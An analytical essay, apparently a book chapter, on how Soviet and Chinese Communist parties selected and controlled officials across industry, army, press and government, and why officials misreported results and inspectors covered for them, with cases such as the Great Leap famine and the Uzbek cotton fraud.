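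The end of the Soviet Union fits this reasoning fairly well. In August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to seize power and sent troops into Moscow, but the troops never stormed the Russian parliament building, where the resistance was centred. Many Soviet officers later continued their careers in the armies of the new states. In Beijing in 1989, by contrast, the army opened fire on civilians to clear the way to Tiananmen Square, though one senior general refused to lead his troops into the city. Neither case shows whether the party had promoted weaker officers to keep itself safe.

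### Two careers in China

A party can also employ able people without giving them much authority. In 1979 the Hungarian writers György Konrád and Iván Szelényi argued that Communist regimes were moving away from this arrangement as loyal administrators and educated specialists merged into one ruling group. Szelényi later decided that the prediction was premature.

In *Career Mobility and the Communist Political Order*, Walder (1995) found two separate career paths in China, one into administration and the other into the professions. He used a 1986 survey of Tianjin that recorded people's current jobs but not their earlier ones, so it was hard to tell whether they had earned a degree or joined the party before or after a promotion.

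Walder and colleagues addressed this problem with life histories. In 1996 a survey asked a nationally representative sample of 3,087 urban adults, aged 20 to 69, about their education and all their past jobs. At some point 9.4% had been middle- or high-level managers, whom the researchers counted as elite administrators, and 6% had been elite professionals, such as engineers, doctors and university teachers. The table shows how much each qualification multiplied the yearly rate at which people first reached one of these positions, after adjusting for sex, age, period and father's occupation.

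| Qualification | Elite administrator | Elite professional |
|---|---|---|
| Party membership, compared with none | 5.3 times | 1.6 times (not statistically significant) |
| High school, compared with less schooling | 2.4 times | 9.0 times |
| College, compared with high school | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) | 6.1 times |

The contrast is clear even though there were only 249 promotions into administration and 119 into the professions. Party membership was the most valuable qualification for a future manager but made little difference to a future doctor, who almost always needed college. In the earlier Tianjin study, college and party membership had seemed about equally useful for entering administration, but Walder and colleagues suspect that its data exaggerated the effect of college.

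People rarely moved between professional and administrative careers. American engineers often become managers, but Chinese professionals were no more likely to become elite administrators than people in ordinary jobs. Professionals with a college education may have been even less likely to do so, though the survey recorded very few such moves. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led China's party in turn from 1989 to 2012, both trained as engineers, but a survey of 3,000 people provides evidence about managers in offices and factories and almost none about the Politburo.

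The simplest explanation is a shortage of graduates. Only 5.9% of people in the Chinese sample born before 1960 had a regular college degree, compared with 19.1% in a similar Russian sample. If the party wanted its own members to make the decisions and the few graduates to work where their skills were most needed, it would put party members with a high-school education in charge of professionals and not insist that the professionals join. If it had required a degree from every manager or party membership from every engineer, it would have had too few candidates for both kinds of job.

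Graduates may also have stayed away by choice. Under Mao, professionals joined the party at about a sixth of the rate of people in ordinary jobs, because the party largely shunned them. By the 1990s the party no longer discriminated against them, but they still did not join at significantly higher rates than other people with the same education. Political office had brought suspicion and obligations, and engineers, who were scarce, could do well without it. Survey data cannot separate the party's preferences from those of the candidates.

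Party membership multiplied the rate of promotion to administrator by 8.4 in 1949–77, 5.5 in 1978–87 and 2.9 in 1988–96. By the last period, a college education mattered about as much as party membership among people who were not already professionals, roughly tripling the rate compared with high school. This change fits the party's campaign in the 1980s for better-educated officials, which Burns describes in *Problems of Communism*. Walder and colleagues point out that it could have happened without market reforms, because the number of graduates was growing and political discrimination against them had ended.

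Li and Walder found that a college education could itself result from party sponsorship. They used the same 1996 urban sample but asked when in life people had joined the party. The rate of joining peaked at age 22 or 23, and half of all members had joined by their eighth year of work. Those who joined young were more likely to return to college as adults with the party's sponsorship and more likely to be promoted later. Li and Walder compare this with an elite that picks promising children early and sends them to special schools. Over time, the party began to choose young recruits for their prior education instead of their "red" family backgrounds, but it continued to sponsor them.

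An official's degree could be a result of political selection. In the study by Walder and colleagues, "college education" included part-time courses for adults, so some of the growing advantage of a degree may have come from people whom the party had already chosen. A young member with a high-school education who took night classes and then became a manager would appear in the data as an educated administrator. By educating loyal members, the party had reduced the trade-off between loyalty and ability, much as the Soviet party had done by educating workers around 1930.

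### Belief or conformity

These selection methods could not directly measure what people believed. Li and Walder describe some Chinese recruits as committed believers, some as ambitious activists who saw party membership as a way to get ahead, and others as passive joiners whom someone at work had recruited. All of them could attend the meetings, help the local secretary and say the right things. In the Mao years, young people competed hard to show conformity and political activism because recruiters judged them on it.

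The rewards of senior office made it worthwhile to imitate loyalty. In 1958 a secretary of the Soviet Central Committee had a basic salary of 8,000 roubles a month, while a telephone operator in the same offices earned 600 to 700. Senior officials also received better housing, holidays and medical care. Lewin writes that these steep differences in pay and privilege made people want to rise, and that they always saw the next post up as the best one.

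A hypothetical example shows the limits of vetting. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants believe in the party's aims and 70 only want its jobs. A strict recruiter accepts all the believers and rejects 40% of the careerists. The new members are then 30 believers and 42 careerists, so fewer than half are believers. Raising officials' pay would attract more careerists and reduce the proportion of believers further. Software intended to measure loyalty has the same difficulty if its only evidence is behaviour.

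Observing people for a long time helps somewhat, because it is harder to keep up a pretence for ten years than for one interview. That is one reason to recruit people young. But a person who conforms for ten years may just have become good at conforming. Kuznetsov's case shows how hard this is to judge. In June 1946 he spoke frankly to his staff about defective aircraft and incompetent ministers. The next year he was telling party officials to elect "courts of honour", which staged mock trials of employees accused of fawning on the West. Lewin finds the difference in tone striking. The speeches are consistent with Kuznetsov believing in the campaign, but also with him saying what he knew Stalin wanted to hear.

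Some writers concluded that Soviet selection favoured subservient careerists, who then chose more people like themselves. Lewin considers this too simple, because even officials under secure party control developed interests of their own and bargained for them. For a ruler, conformity may be enough in ordinary times. Walder describes Communist parties as giving careers to the loyal to promote conformity and discipline, and a conforming official will usually carry out an instruction whatever he thinks of it. The difference between conformity and belief matters when officials no longer benefit from obeying. The Soviet party still had about 15 million members in the summer of 1991, but very few of them tried to defend it when Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, suspended its activities there that August and banned it in November. Some had probably lost their faith in it during the 1980s,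 which nobody could have predicted from the files compiled when they joined.

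## One personnel system across industry, army, press and government

In the Soviet Union, the same party office in Moscow kept files on generals, newspaper editors and steelworks directors. Lewin reports that under a reorganization in 1946–47, the Central Committee's cadre department was to have 28 sections, including ones for the armed forces, publishing, art, finance and each main branch of industry. The department therefore handled careers in all four of Mann's kinds of power: ideological, economic, military and political.

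### What the lists covered

In 1946 the department broke down its central list by field:

| Field | Posts | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Party and youth league | 10,533 | 24.6% |
| Industry | 8,808 | 20.5% |
| General state administration | 4,082 | 9.5% |
| Defence | 3,954 | 9.2% |
| Culture, art and science | 2,305 | 5.4% |
| Transport | not given | 4.4% |
| Agriculture | 1,548 | 3.6% |
| State security and public order | 1,331 | 3.1% |
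| Prosecutors and courts | 1,242 | 2.9% |
| Foreign relations | 1,169 | 2.7% |
| Construction | 1,106 | 2.6% |
| Procurement and trade | 1,022 | 2.4% |
| Social services | 767 | 1.8% |
| Trade unions and cooperatives | 763 | 1.8% |
| Planning, records and inspection | 575 | 1.3% |
| Finance and credit | 406 | 1.0% |

Lewin's percentages fit the draft total of 42,894 posts, not the later count of 41,883. Transport's share is about 1,900 posts. The shares add up to 96.8%, so the breakdown omits roughly 1,400 posts.

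The party's offices and the youth league had a quarter of the posts. Industry, transport, agriculture, construction, trade, planning and finance together had about 36%, so the people who ran the economy were the largest group on the list. The army and the police had 12%. But the number of posts is a poor guide to a field's importance. Planning, records and inspection had fewer posts than the trade unions and cooperatives, yet the planners decided how much steel each ministry would get.

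China's central list of 1984 covered much the same fields. Burns printed it in full in *Problems of Communism*, and the table below regroups it and gives examples. There are no totals by field to compare with the Soviet ones.

| Field | Examples of posts that needed the Central Committee's prior approval |
|---|---|
| Party offices | Heads of Central Committee departments, president of the Central Party School |
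| Press | Chief editors of *People's Daily*, *Guangming Daily* and *China Daily*, head of the New China News Agency |
| Legislature and courts | Members of the legislature's standing committee, president of the Supreme People's Court |
| Government and diplomacy | Premier, ministers, ambassadors, consuls general |
| Banks and corporations | Presidents of the central bank and the large state banks, heads of the offshore oil, tobacco and silk corporations |
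| Armed police | Commander, chief of staff, heads of the political and logistics departments |
| Mass organizations | Leaders of the trade union federation, the youth league, the women's federation and the writers' association |
| Provinces | Party secretaries, governors, presidents of the high courts |
| Universities | Presidents and party secretaries of ten institutions |
| Enterprises and research institutes | Managers of the Anshan steelworks, the Daqing oil field, two car factories and a nuclear research institute |
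| Museums and hospitals | Heads of the Palace Museum, the Museum of the Chinese Revolution and Beijing Hospital |

The number of posts listed for an institution shows how much Beijing cared about it. For three big steel companies, including Baoshan near Shanghai, the list covered only the party secretary and the manager. For Anshan, another steel company, it also covered the deputy managers, the chief engineer, the chief accountant and the chief economist. The list included museums as well as oil fields and nuclear research. One of them, the Museum of the Chinese Revolution, presented the party's own history, which may explain why it was listed.

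### Ministries, courts and provinces

In many countries, governors, judges and prosecutors are supposed to check one another. In each Chinese province, the 1984 list covered the governor, the chair of the provincial congress, the president of the high court and the chief prosecutor, as well as the party secretary above them. This gave Beijing some protection against a governor who wanted to pick his own judges, but did much less to protect a citizen with a complaint against the party, because the judge and the prosecutor both owed their posts to the party.

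A common scale of ranks made it easier to move people between fields. In China a minister has the same rank as a provincial governor, and a bureau head in a central ministry has the same rank as the head of a prefecture. The heads of the largest state companies rank as vice-ministers. The party can therefore move someone from a company to a city government without promoting or demoting them.

Some careers crossed several fields. Brezhnev went from regional party secretary to political officer in the army during the war. He returned to regional party work in 1946, became a deputy head of the armed forces' political administration in 1953, and was the formal head of state by 1960. Dmitry Ustinov ran the armaments industry during the war, became a Central Committee secretary in 1965 and took over the defence ministry in 1976, although he had never commanded troops.

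### State enterprises

Soviet industry had more listed posts than any other field outside the party, but the party struggled to control who filled them. In 1947 Kuznetsov, the Central Committee secretary for cadres, complained that ministries were filling or vacating posts on the central list without permission. Some made 70–90% of their decisions on such posts this way and asked for approval much later. Ministers preferred to settle appointments with the Council of Ministers, which already handled most of their other business. Kuznetsov joked that they raised staffing there alongside metal, cement and timber.

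The cadre department's staff admitted that the sections dealing with powerful ministries had become an "appendage" of those ministries. Party officials who took bonuses and gifts from managers had even less reason to object. In 1946 the leadership told the central party staff to stop managing the economy and concentrate on choosing and supervising people. By early 1949 it had given up on this and created separate party departments for heavy industry, transport, agriculture and other branches. Lewin thinks these departments were bound to get involved in management again. This seems hard to avoid, because judging a minister of steel requires some knowledge of steel production.

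China has tried to solve this problem by giving the same person a party job and a management job. The top posts at a large state company are party secretary, general manager and, if it has a board of directors, board chair. *Firm Control* (Leutert, 2018) covers the roughly 50 most important companies owned by the central government. On average, one person held at least two of these posts in 76% of the companies under Hu Jintao, who led the country until 2012–13, and in 89% during Xi Jinping's first term. By 2017 the party secretary was also the board chair in more than 90% of them, partly because many had only recently set up boards.

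Party regulations issued at the end of 2019 made it a general rule that the party committee must discuss a major business decision before the board or the managers make it, according to the text published by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The rule covers company strategy, restructuring and questions of principle in large investments. Committee members who also sit on the board must carry out the committee's decision there. Where they hold most of the seats, the board is unlikely to change that decision much.

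Since 2018 China has also allowed several hundred state firms to hire managers on contract through open competition, without requiring party membership, though the party still chooses the chair.

The party also moves executives between companies. Leutert counted 14 transfers of top executives between the core companies in the ten years under Hu and 19 in the first five under Xi, so the yearly rate rose from 1.4 to 3.8. Rotation makes it harder for executives to build a personal following or to put their company's interests ahead of the party's. It does less to control what happens in the subsidiaries. The average number of subsidiaries per central state enterprise rose from 82 to 191 between 2003 and 2010, and a new chair from another industry might need years to learn what they all did.

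#### From company to government

Executives also move into party and government posts. *Eldest Sons of the Republic* (Liu 2025) followed 211 people who led central state enterprises between March 2003 and March 2018. Chinese officials sometimes call the most political of these enterprises the "eldest sons of the Republic". The government publishes no list of them, so Liu identified 62 companies whose heads had vice-ministerial rank and whose business the government considered important to national security. The table shows what happened to the leaders of these 62 companies and of the other central state enterprises when they left their jobs.

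| Where departing leaders went | "Eldest son" companies | Other central companies |
|---|---|---|
| Party or government post, Hu's first term | 25.6% | 7.4% |
| Party or government post, Xi's first term | 41.0% | 0% |
| Paid post after retirement, Xi's first term | 0% | 41.7% |

Miao Wei's career shows how a move out of industry can lead to promotion. He was general manager and party secretary of Dongfeng, a large vehicle maker, until 2005, when he became party secretary of the city of Wuhan. In 2008 he became a vice-minister in the industry ministry. All these posts had the same rank, but the move to Wuhan had made him a civil servant, and in 2010 he became the minister.

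Liu explains the pattern with a theory of incentives by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. High pay works well when an employee has one goal and the employer can measure the results. But the head of an oil company may have to make a profit, hold down fuel prices and secure supplies in a crisis. If his pay depended on profit, he would have a reason to neglect the other two. If the reward is a better post later, the party can judge his whole record. That prospect must be a strong attraction to outweigh the difference in pay. The chair of State Grid, the national electricity company, earned 900,000 yuan a year, while an official of the same rank earned about 120,000.

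This explanation is sensible, but Liu's data cannot confirm it. Every company in the first group had, by definition, both a higher administrative rank and a security role, and only one company in the study had the rank without the role. Leaders of the higher-ranked companies may have moved into government more often simply because their rank fitted more senior posts there. Liu also does not examine whether the executives who moved had run their companies well.

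Promotion rates also depend on what counts as a promotion. Liu counts transfers at the same rank because they are usually a necessary step toward a higher one. Liu also cites two earlier studies of state-enterprise leaders. One included moves to higher-ranking companies and found a promotion rate of 4.24%, while the other counted only formal rises in administrative rank and found a rate of 0.35%.

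Movement in the other direction fell. The share of newly appointed company leaders who had taken part in exchanges with posts outside the state enterprises dropped from 39.5% in Hu's first term to 24.2% in Xi's first term. The party was taking more officials from its most political companies while relying more on people with business careers to run those companies.

### Commanders and political officers

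The Soviet party controlled its army through appointments and by putting a party official, the political officer, beside each commander. The practice began in 1918, when Trotsky was building the Red Army. He had too few trained officers, so he recruited tens of thousands who had served the tsar, and many Bolsheviks expected them to change sides.

Under the party's system of dual command, a military commander's order was valid only if the political officer, then called a commissar, also signed it. The commissar's signature meant only that he saw no treason in the order. He was not supposed to judge whether an attack was a good idea. In practice the two questions were hard to separate, because a commissar without military training might suspect treason in any order to retreat.

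Dual command also slowed decisions and left nobody fully responsible for a defeat. Soviet leaders abolished it and brought it back several times:

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| April 1918 | Commissars countersign orders | The new army depends on the tsar's former officers |
| From 1925 | Gradual move to a single commander | More commanders are party members |
| May 1937 | Commissars return | Stalin's purge of the army is beginning |
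| August 1940 | Single command again | The army has fought badly in Finland |
| July 1941 | Commissars return | The army is retreating from the German invasion |
| October 1942 | Single command for good | The battle of Stalingrad is under way |

After 1942 the political officer was the commander's deputy. He ran political education, looked after morale and discipline, and reported to a separate chain of political departments. The armed forces' Main Political Administration headed this chain and also had the standing of a Central Committee department.

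Soviet leaders mostly brought commissars back when they doubted the officers' loyalty and dropped them when they cared more about how well the army fought. The war with Germany complicates this pattern, because Stalin restored the commissars in 1941 and removed them in 1942, though he faced military disaster both times. By the autumn of 1942, however, Soviet commanders had fought for more than a year without defecting en masse, so he had better reason to trust them.

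Western scholars later disagreed about what political officers did in peacetime. Roman Kolkowicz argued in *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967) that the party and the army were natural opponents. Officers wanted professional independence, and the party, which feared any group that had it, used political officers to watch them. Timothy Colton disputed this in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979). He found that political officers usually worked as the commander's partners. They lived in the same garrison, made their careers in the same army and had a stake in the unit's good reputation. When something went wrong, they often helped the commander deal with it quietly.

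Colton's account is more convincing for everyday life after 1942, because a deputy had little reason to write a bad report if he would share the blame for it. The party also got information from the secret police, which ran its own informers in the army and reported through its own chain of command.

But political officers could turn against the commanders they worked with when the leadership wanted them to. In October 1957 the head of the Main Political Administration, Aleksei Zheltov, complained to the party leaders that Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister and the most famous Soviet commander of the war, was restricting political work in the army. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov within days. The episode suggests that political officers were more useful for building a case against a commander the leaders already distrusted than for finding out which commanders to distrust.

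China's army kept dual leadership, in which a unit's commander and political commissar have equal standing. Major decisions go to the unit's party committee, whose secretary is usually the commissar. China's generals, unlike Soviet ones, were also on a separate list under the Central Military Commission. Burns notes that the Soviet central list included political officers down to division level. China's armed police, an internal security force, were on the civilian list in 1984.

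Civilian and military posts are on separate lists, and the party's civilian Organization Department does not manage the generals. This makes the chair of the Military Commission very powerful. Deng Xiaoping held that post for most of the 1980s while other men led the party. Jiang Zemin kept it for nearly two years after he handed the party leadership to Hu in 2002. Xi Jinping took both posts at once in 2012 and has since removed many senior generals. In 2018 he also put the armed police entirely under the commission. China's civilian and military personnel systems are therefore joined mainly at the top, under the man who holds both posts.

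### The press, culture and religion

Control of appointments let the party influence a newspaper without reading every article in advance, although Soviet censors also read articles before publication. An editor who wants to keep his post will usually work out for himself what his superiors would dislike. In China the Organization Department shares control of appointments with the party's Propaganda Department, which by 1980 again managed the leading posts at the party newspapers, the news agencies, the Ministry of Culture and the associations of writers and artists.

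Even approved editors could misjudge what the party wanted, or ignore it. In the spring of 1989, with China's leaders divided over the student protests, *People's Daily* covered the protesters with some sympathy. After the army cleared Tiananmen Square, the party replaced the paper's director and chief editor. The new chief editor, Shao Huaze, had run propaganda in the army's political department. Careful selection of editors had not prevented the sympathetic coverage, but the party could quickly bring in a replacement from another field.

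In the Soviet Union, Lev Mekhlis also moved between the press, the army and the government. He edited *Pravda*, the party's main newspaper, for most of the 1930s, took over the army's political administration at the end of 1937 and later ran the ministry that inspected other ministries. In 1942 Stalin sent him to Crimea to oversee an army group. He bullied its commander and interfered in military decisions. In May the Germans destroyed much of the force, and Stalin demoted him. The common personnel system had made it easy to put a trusted editor in a position to overrule generals, even though he was not a competent soldier.

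The party oversaw religion through its United Front Work Department, which dealt with groups outside the party. Burns found that the department managed the leading posts in the government's Religious Affairs Bureau. The bureau's party core group, whose members had to be atheists like all party members, had its own list of posts, through which it decided who could lead the official national Buddhist, Muslim, Protestant, Catholic and Taoist associations.

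### Moving people and closing exits

The single personnel system was most useful to the Soviet party during the Second World War. The party's cadre department selected and placed 96,000 officials, an average of about 2,000 a month during the war with Germany. Factories were moving east, new armies needed political officers, and recaptured towns needed administrations. No ministry or company could refuse to release someone the party wanted elsewhere. One official recalled that it was hard to tell where the Central Committee's staff ended and the ministries or the State Defence Committee, the wartime cabinet, began.

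Many of these appointments were hasty, and Kuznetsov admitted in 1946 that some had ended very badly. Other countries also redeployed people in wartime without a nomenklatura. American companies, for example, lent executives to the government, some for a nominal dollar a year. But the Soviet party could also move people like this in peacetime, when a manager elsewhere could have refused.

A single personnel system could also leave a dismissed official with no other institution to turn to. When President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, MacArthur came home to huge parades, criticized the president's policy before Congress and later chaired the board of a large company. After Khrushchev dismissed Marshal Zhukov, Zhukov lost his seats in the party leadership and soon had to retire. He had no independent newspaper to write for, no private company to join and no election to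 enter. Censors went through his memoirs before they were published in 1969.

An able Chinese official can now make a living without the party's approval, which was hardly possible in the Soviet Union. Many officials left government for business in the 1990s, and a vice-mayor who is tired of the party can start a company. The company will still need licences from officials and perhaps loans from state banks, so the party keeps some power over people who leave their posts.

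### Was it the personnel system that held the party-state together?

The secret police, the economic plan and a shared ideology could each also explain the party-state's unity. All of them mattered, and their effects are hard to separate because they usually operated together.

The case that officials obeyed out of fear of the police is strongest for the Stalin years. In 1937–38 the police arrested officials in every field, including the people who kept the appointment lists, so the lists can hardly explain this obedience. Even then, Stalin could remove the police chiefs, as he did Genrikh Yagoda in 1936 and Nikolai Yezhov in 1938. Both were later shot. Mass terror ended after Stalin's death in 1953, but the party-state held together for more than three decades afterward. The police still watched and sometimes imprisoned dissidents, but most officials who displeased the party now risked their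 careers rather than their lives.

Soviet factories depended on the plan for materials and orders, which tied them to the centre. China gradually replaced most central planning with markets from the late 1970s, but the party went on appointing the heads of the large state companies, banks and provinces. A party-state can evidently survive without a comprehensive plan. The Chinese party has had less control over private firms, whose owners it does not appoint.

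Shared beliefs did not guarantee obedience either. In 1948 Stalin broke with Josip Broz Tito, Yugoslavia's Communist leader, and called on party members there to replace him. The two parties shared a Marxist doctrine and had similar organizations, but Tito controlled appointments in Belgrade and stayed in power. Stalin also had no troops in the country, so appointments alone may not have saved Tito. Inside the Soviet Union, leaders worried that belief was weakening. In 1947 Kuznetsov told the heads of party schools that the party's programme amounted to Stalin's constitution and the five-year plan, which offered little to inspire people.

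The case for the personnel system is that the other three depended on it. The party leadership could replace the police chief, the head of the planning agency and the editor of *Pravda*, so none of them could build a rival organization for long without risking dismissal. This seems to me the best explanation of why the police and the army did not take over from the party after Stalin died, though luck and rivalries among the leaders also played a part.

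Lewin is more sceptical, arguing that if the lists had worked as intended, the party would not have needed so many "special" and "extraordinary" envoys and departments to enforce its wishes. These bodies rarely lasted, because officials resisted any agency that controlled them effectively. Party membership also meant less once nearly everyone in a senior post had it. A minister who belonged to the party still wanted more steel and money for his ministry, and his career depended on getting them.

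Lewin is right that the party had much more control over who held a post than over what that person did there. But an official can fight hard for his ministry's budget without threatening the party's rule. The personnel system was best at keeping ambitious people competing for posts inside the party-state.

In the last Soviet years, contested elections gave officials a way to advance without the party's approval. In November 1987 the party removed Boris Yeltsin as its Moscow secretary and gave him a minor job in construction. A few years earlier that would have ended his political career. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, allowed contested elections to a new national legislature in March 1989, and Yeltsin won the Moscow seat with about 89% of the vote against the director of a large car factory. He was elected president of Russia in June 1991 and later banned the party. Gorbachev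 had also loosened censorship, cut back the party's role in the economy and given more room to nationalists in the republics, so no one can say how far the party's loss of control over careers caused the Soviet collapse.

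## Why officials misreported and inspectors covered for them

The party could dismiss a minister within days, but it often had little besides his own figures to judge him by. The centre set targets, such as a tonnage of steel or cotton, but could not watch the furnaces and fields itself. It relied on reports from the officials in charge of them, and it tended to promote those whose reports looked best.

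This gave officials a reason to understate what their farms or factories could produce before the centre set a target, because a low target was easier to meet. At the end of the year, it gave them a reason to overstate what they had produced. Soviet planners knew that officials understated capacity, and usually set each new target somewhat above the last reported result. Economists call this the ratchet, and it made exaggeration harder to sustain over time. Suppose a region produces 100 tonnes, reports 110 and receives a new target 5% above the reported figure, or 115.5. If it produces 100 tonnes again, the official has to invent 15.5 tonnes instead of 10 to meet the target, and reporting the true figure could expose the earlier lie.

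### When a false report pays

An official who thinks only of his career will lie if his gain (B) exceeds the chance that someone catches him (p) multiplied by the penalty (F):

B > p × F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promotion is worth 100 to an official and that a false report raises his chance of getting it from 20% to 50%. His expected gain from lying is then 30. If the penalty for being caught is 200 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is 20, so he lies. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is 40, so he tells the truth. The break-even chance of detection is 15%.

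Officials differ in honesty and nerve, but competition pushes all of them to inflate their figures. When neighbouring regions exaggerate, an ordinary honest result looks like a failure, so an official gains more by exaggerating too.

The usual answer to misreporting is to send an inspector, but the official may pay the inspector to stay silent. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a supervisor sometimes finds evidence about an agent that the principal lacks. The supervisor can show or hide this evidence but cannot forge it, and the agent can secretly pay the supervisor to hide it.

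In the invented example, the inspector earns 20 for exposing a false report and the official loses 200, so any bribe between 20 and 200 leaves both better off than exposure would. The table shows how this changes the official's choice when he gains 30 from lying.

| Situation | Expected cost of lying | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of detection, honest inspector | 20 | Yes |
| 20% chance of detection, honest inspector | 40 | No |
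| 20% chance, inspector accepts a bribe of 30 | 6 | Yes |
| 20% chance, inspector demands a bribe of 110 | 22 | Yes |
| 20% chance, inspector's reward for exposure rises to 160 | At least 32 | No |

A harsher penalty may not help. If the penalty were 400, the official would be willing to pay more for silence, but an inspector who settled for 30 would still cost him only 30. In Tirole's model, the principal can instead reward the inspector with more than the agent can offer. The principal can also reduce the agent's stake in the result, which gives the agent less reason to bribe the inspector but also less reason to work hard.

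An inspector in a party-state might cover for a manager even without a bribe. Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers and engineers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), and they described "family circles" in which the director, the chief accountant and the factory's party secretary protected one another. The party secretary was supposed to report abuses, but his superiors judged him partly by whether the factory met its plan, so exposing a false report would also expose his own failure.

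### How ministries won over party secretaries

According to Lewin, party documents from 1946–47 describe how economic ministries and their agencies bought the silence of local party secretaries with bonuses and valuable gifts. They also built the secretaries dachas (country houses), improved their homes and found their families places in good sanatoriums. Managers paid for all this with state money that the secretaries were supposed to protect. In Tirole's model, by contrast, the agent pays for the bribe himself, which limits what he will offer.

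During the war, the practice of party officials taking payments from the agencies they supervised had spread through the whole hierarchy. By 1947, when many people were close to famine, some party bosses were demanding food and goods from enterprises. Kuznetsov, the secretary for cadres, called the payments "in essence a form of bribe" that made party officials dependent on the agencies.

The central party staff knew about the payments and did not report them. Lewin surmises that the staff had got used to them. Stalin heard about the payments from Mekhlis, whose Ministry of State Control could report to him directly. Mekhlis's inspectors had less to lose from exposing the payments than the party staff, who had let them continue.

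Ministries weakened supervision further by routinely filling listed posts without the party's consent. Managers hired relatives and covered up their incompetence, and people bought and sold positions in the supply and trade agencies. A manager who owed his job to the minister was unlikely to tell the party that the minister's figures were false.

This evidence is limited because Kuznetsov was trying to strengthen his own department, and the documents call the payments "very vast" without giving a figure. He also told his staff that their aviation section had known during the war that factories were delivering defective aircraft, and had said nothing. This apparent case of a captured inspector is misleading. Lewin notes that the charges against the aircraft minister and other officials were bogus, and that most of the accused survived to be cleared under Khrushchev. Tirole assumes that inspectors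 cannot forge evidence, but Stalin's police could. Where evidence can be forged, large rewards for exposing wrongdoing also encourage false accusations.

### Grain and ambition in the Great Leap

The worst false reports were about food. After Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, Chinese provincial officials competed to announce record harvests. The government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for that year, but later official statistics put the harvest at 200 million. The state based its grain demands on the inflated figures. In 1959 it took about 40% of a much smaller real harvest, though it later sold some back to the villages. Estimates of famine deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million.

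Rural officials under Stalin had faced similar pressure. Bernstein (1984), in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*, writes that fulfilling grain quotas became their "first commandment", whatever the conditions on the farms.

Some Chinese provinces took far more grain than others. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) tried to explain the difference by the lead​ers' career prospects. They compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below. Promotion to full membership brought status, privileges and power, but a full member could rise only to the Politburo, which was largely closed to people who hadn't had a leading role in the revolution. If ambition made officials radical, alternate members should have taken more grain.

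Kung and Chen reported that the rate of excess grain procurement was about 3% higher in provinces under alternate members, and that the excess death rate was higher by about 1.11 per 1,000 people. In a province of 30 million, that would mean about 33,000 more deaths in a year. They also reported that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

These numbers are no longer safe to use. In a 2023 *Expression of Concern*, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include misreported statistical models and wrongly calculated indicators. Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis to check. The editors referred readers to a 2014 critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, and to a new study by Kung himself.

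*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. These officials should be similar in most other ways, so a large difference between them is better evidence that membership itself mattered. The paper found that the gap in grain procurement near the line was three times the average gap between all full and all alternate members. This fits the career explanation, since the alternates nearest the line had the most reason to hope for promotion. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so the comparison must rest on very few people.

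The excessive procurement has other explanations. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that famine deaths were higher in places that produced more grain per person. They argued that the government had set procurement levels in advance and could not adjust them when harvests fell. Under such a rigid system, even an official with no ambition would have taken too much grain.

Rewarding radicalism may also have changed who held office. The blog post *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine* (2011) suggests that sincere Communists had their own interpretations of the doctrine and sometimes objected to a policy, while careerists would do whatever the leader rewarded. Over time, careerists would fill the upper ranks. The post presents this as an untested sketch. The idea is plausible, though some sincere believers surely wanted the Great Leap as much as Mao did.

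Career incentives probably made the famine worse in some provinces, but the statistical evidence is too weak to say by how much.

### The Uzbek cotton fraud

Officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported false cotton figures for years. Sharof Rashidov led the republic's party from 1959 until his death in 1983. Moscow kept asking for more cotton, and Uzbekistan's leaders promised about 6 million tonnes a year, more than its farms could reliably grow.

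The fraud depended on people at every stage. Farms recorded cotton that nobody had picked, and collection stations issued receipts for it. The plants that separated fibre from seed wrote off some of the missing cotton as waste or moisture. Some textile mills elsewhere in the Soviet Union took bribes to sign for deliveries that never came. The state paid for the nonexistent cotton, and the officials along the chain shared the money.

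Many people knew about the fraud, but none of them ended it, because after the first falsely reported harvest they had all signed records that implicated them. A station manager who exposed a farm would have had to explain his own receipts. Officials in Moscow also had reasons not to look too closely, because the Uzbek figures helped the whole country meet its plan and Rashidov had Brezhnev's protection.

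In April 1983, a few months after Brezhnev's death, the KGB arrested the head of the Bukhara region's economic crime police as he took a bribe. His unit was supposed to catch embezzlers. The investigation spread to Uzbekistan's leaders and to Moscow, where a court convicted Brezhnev's son-in-law, a former deputy interior minister, of corruption in 1988.

Investigators estimated that officials had reported 4 to 5 million tonnes of cotton that did not exist over about five years, roughly 15% of the reported harvest. That figure deserves some caution because the two best-known investigators, Telman Gdlyan and Nikolai Ivanov, were later accused of forcing confessions. After independence, Uzbekistan pardoned many of the people convicted and restored Rashidov's reputation. Still, few historians doubt that the fraud was very large.

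### China's target contracts

In the 1980s Chinese county governments began having township leaders sign yearly contracts listing their targets. Maria Edin found in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003) that some targets counted for more than others. Leaders who missed a few of the most important ones, such as birth control and public order, could lose credit for everything else they had done that year.

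*Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) reproduces the scorecard that Laiwu, a district in Shandong province, used to assess township leaders in 2017. It had 38 items worth 1,000 points. Construction projects and attracting investment were worth 100 points each, tax and other revenue 80, and party building and related political work 230. Eight further items gave the district a veto, so a failure on workplace safety, food safety, pollution or fire deaths, for example, disqualified a leader whatever the total score.

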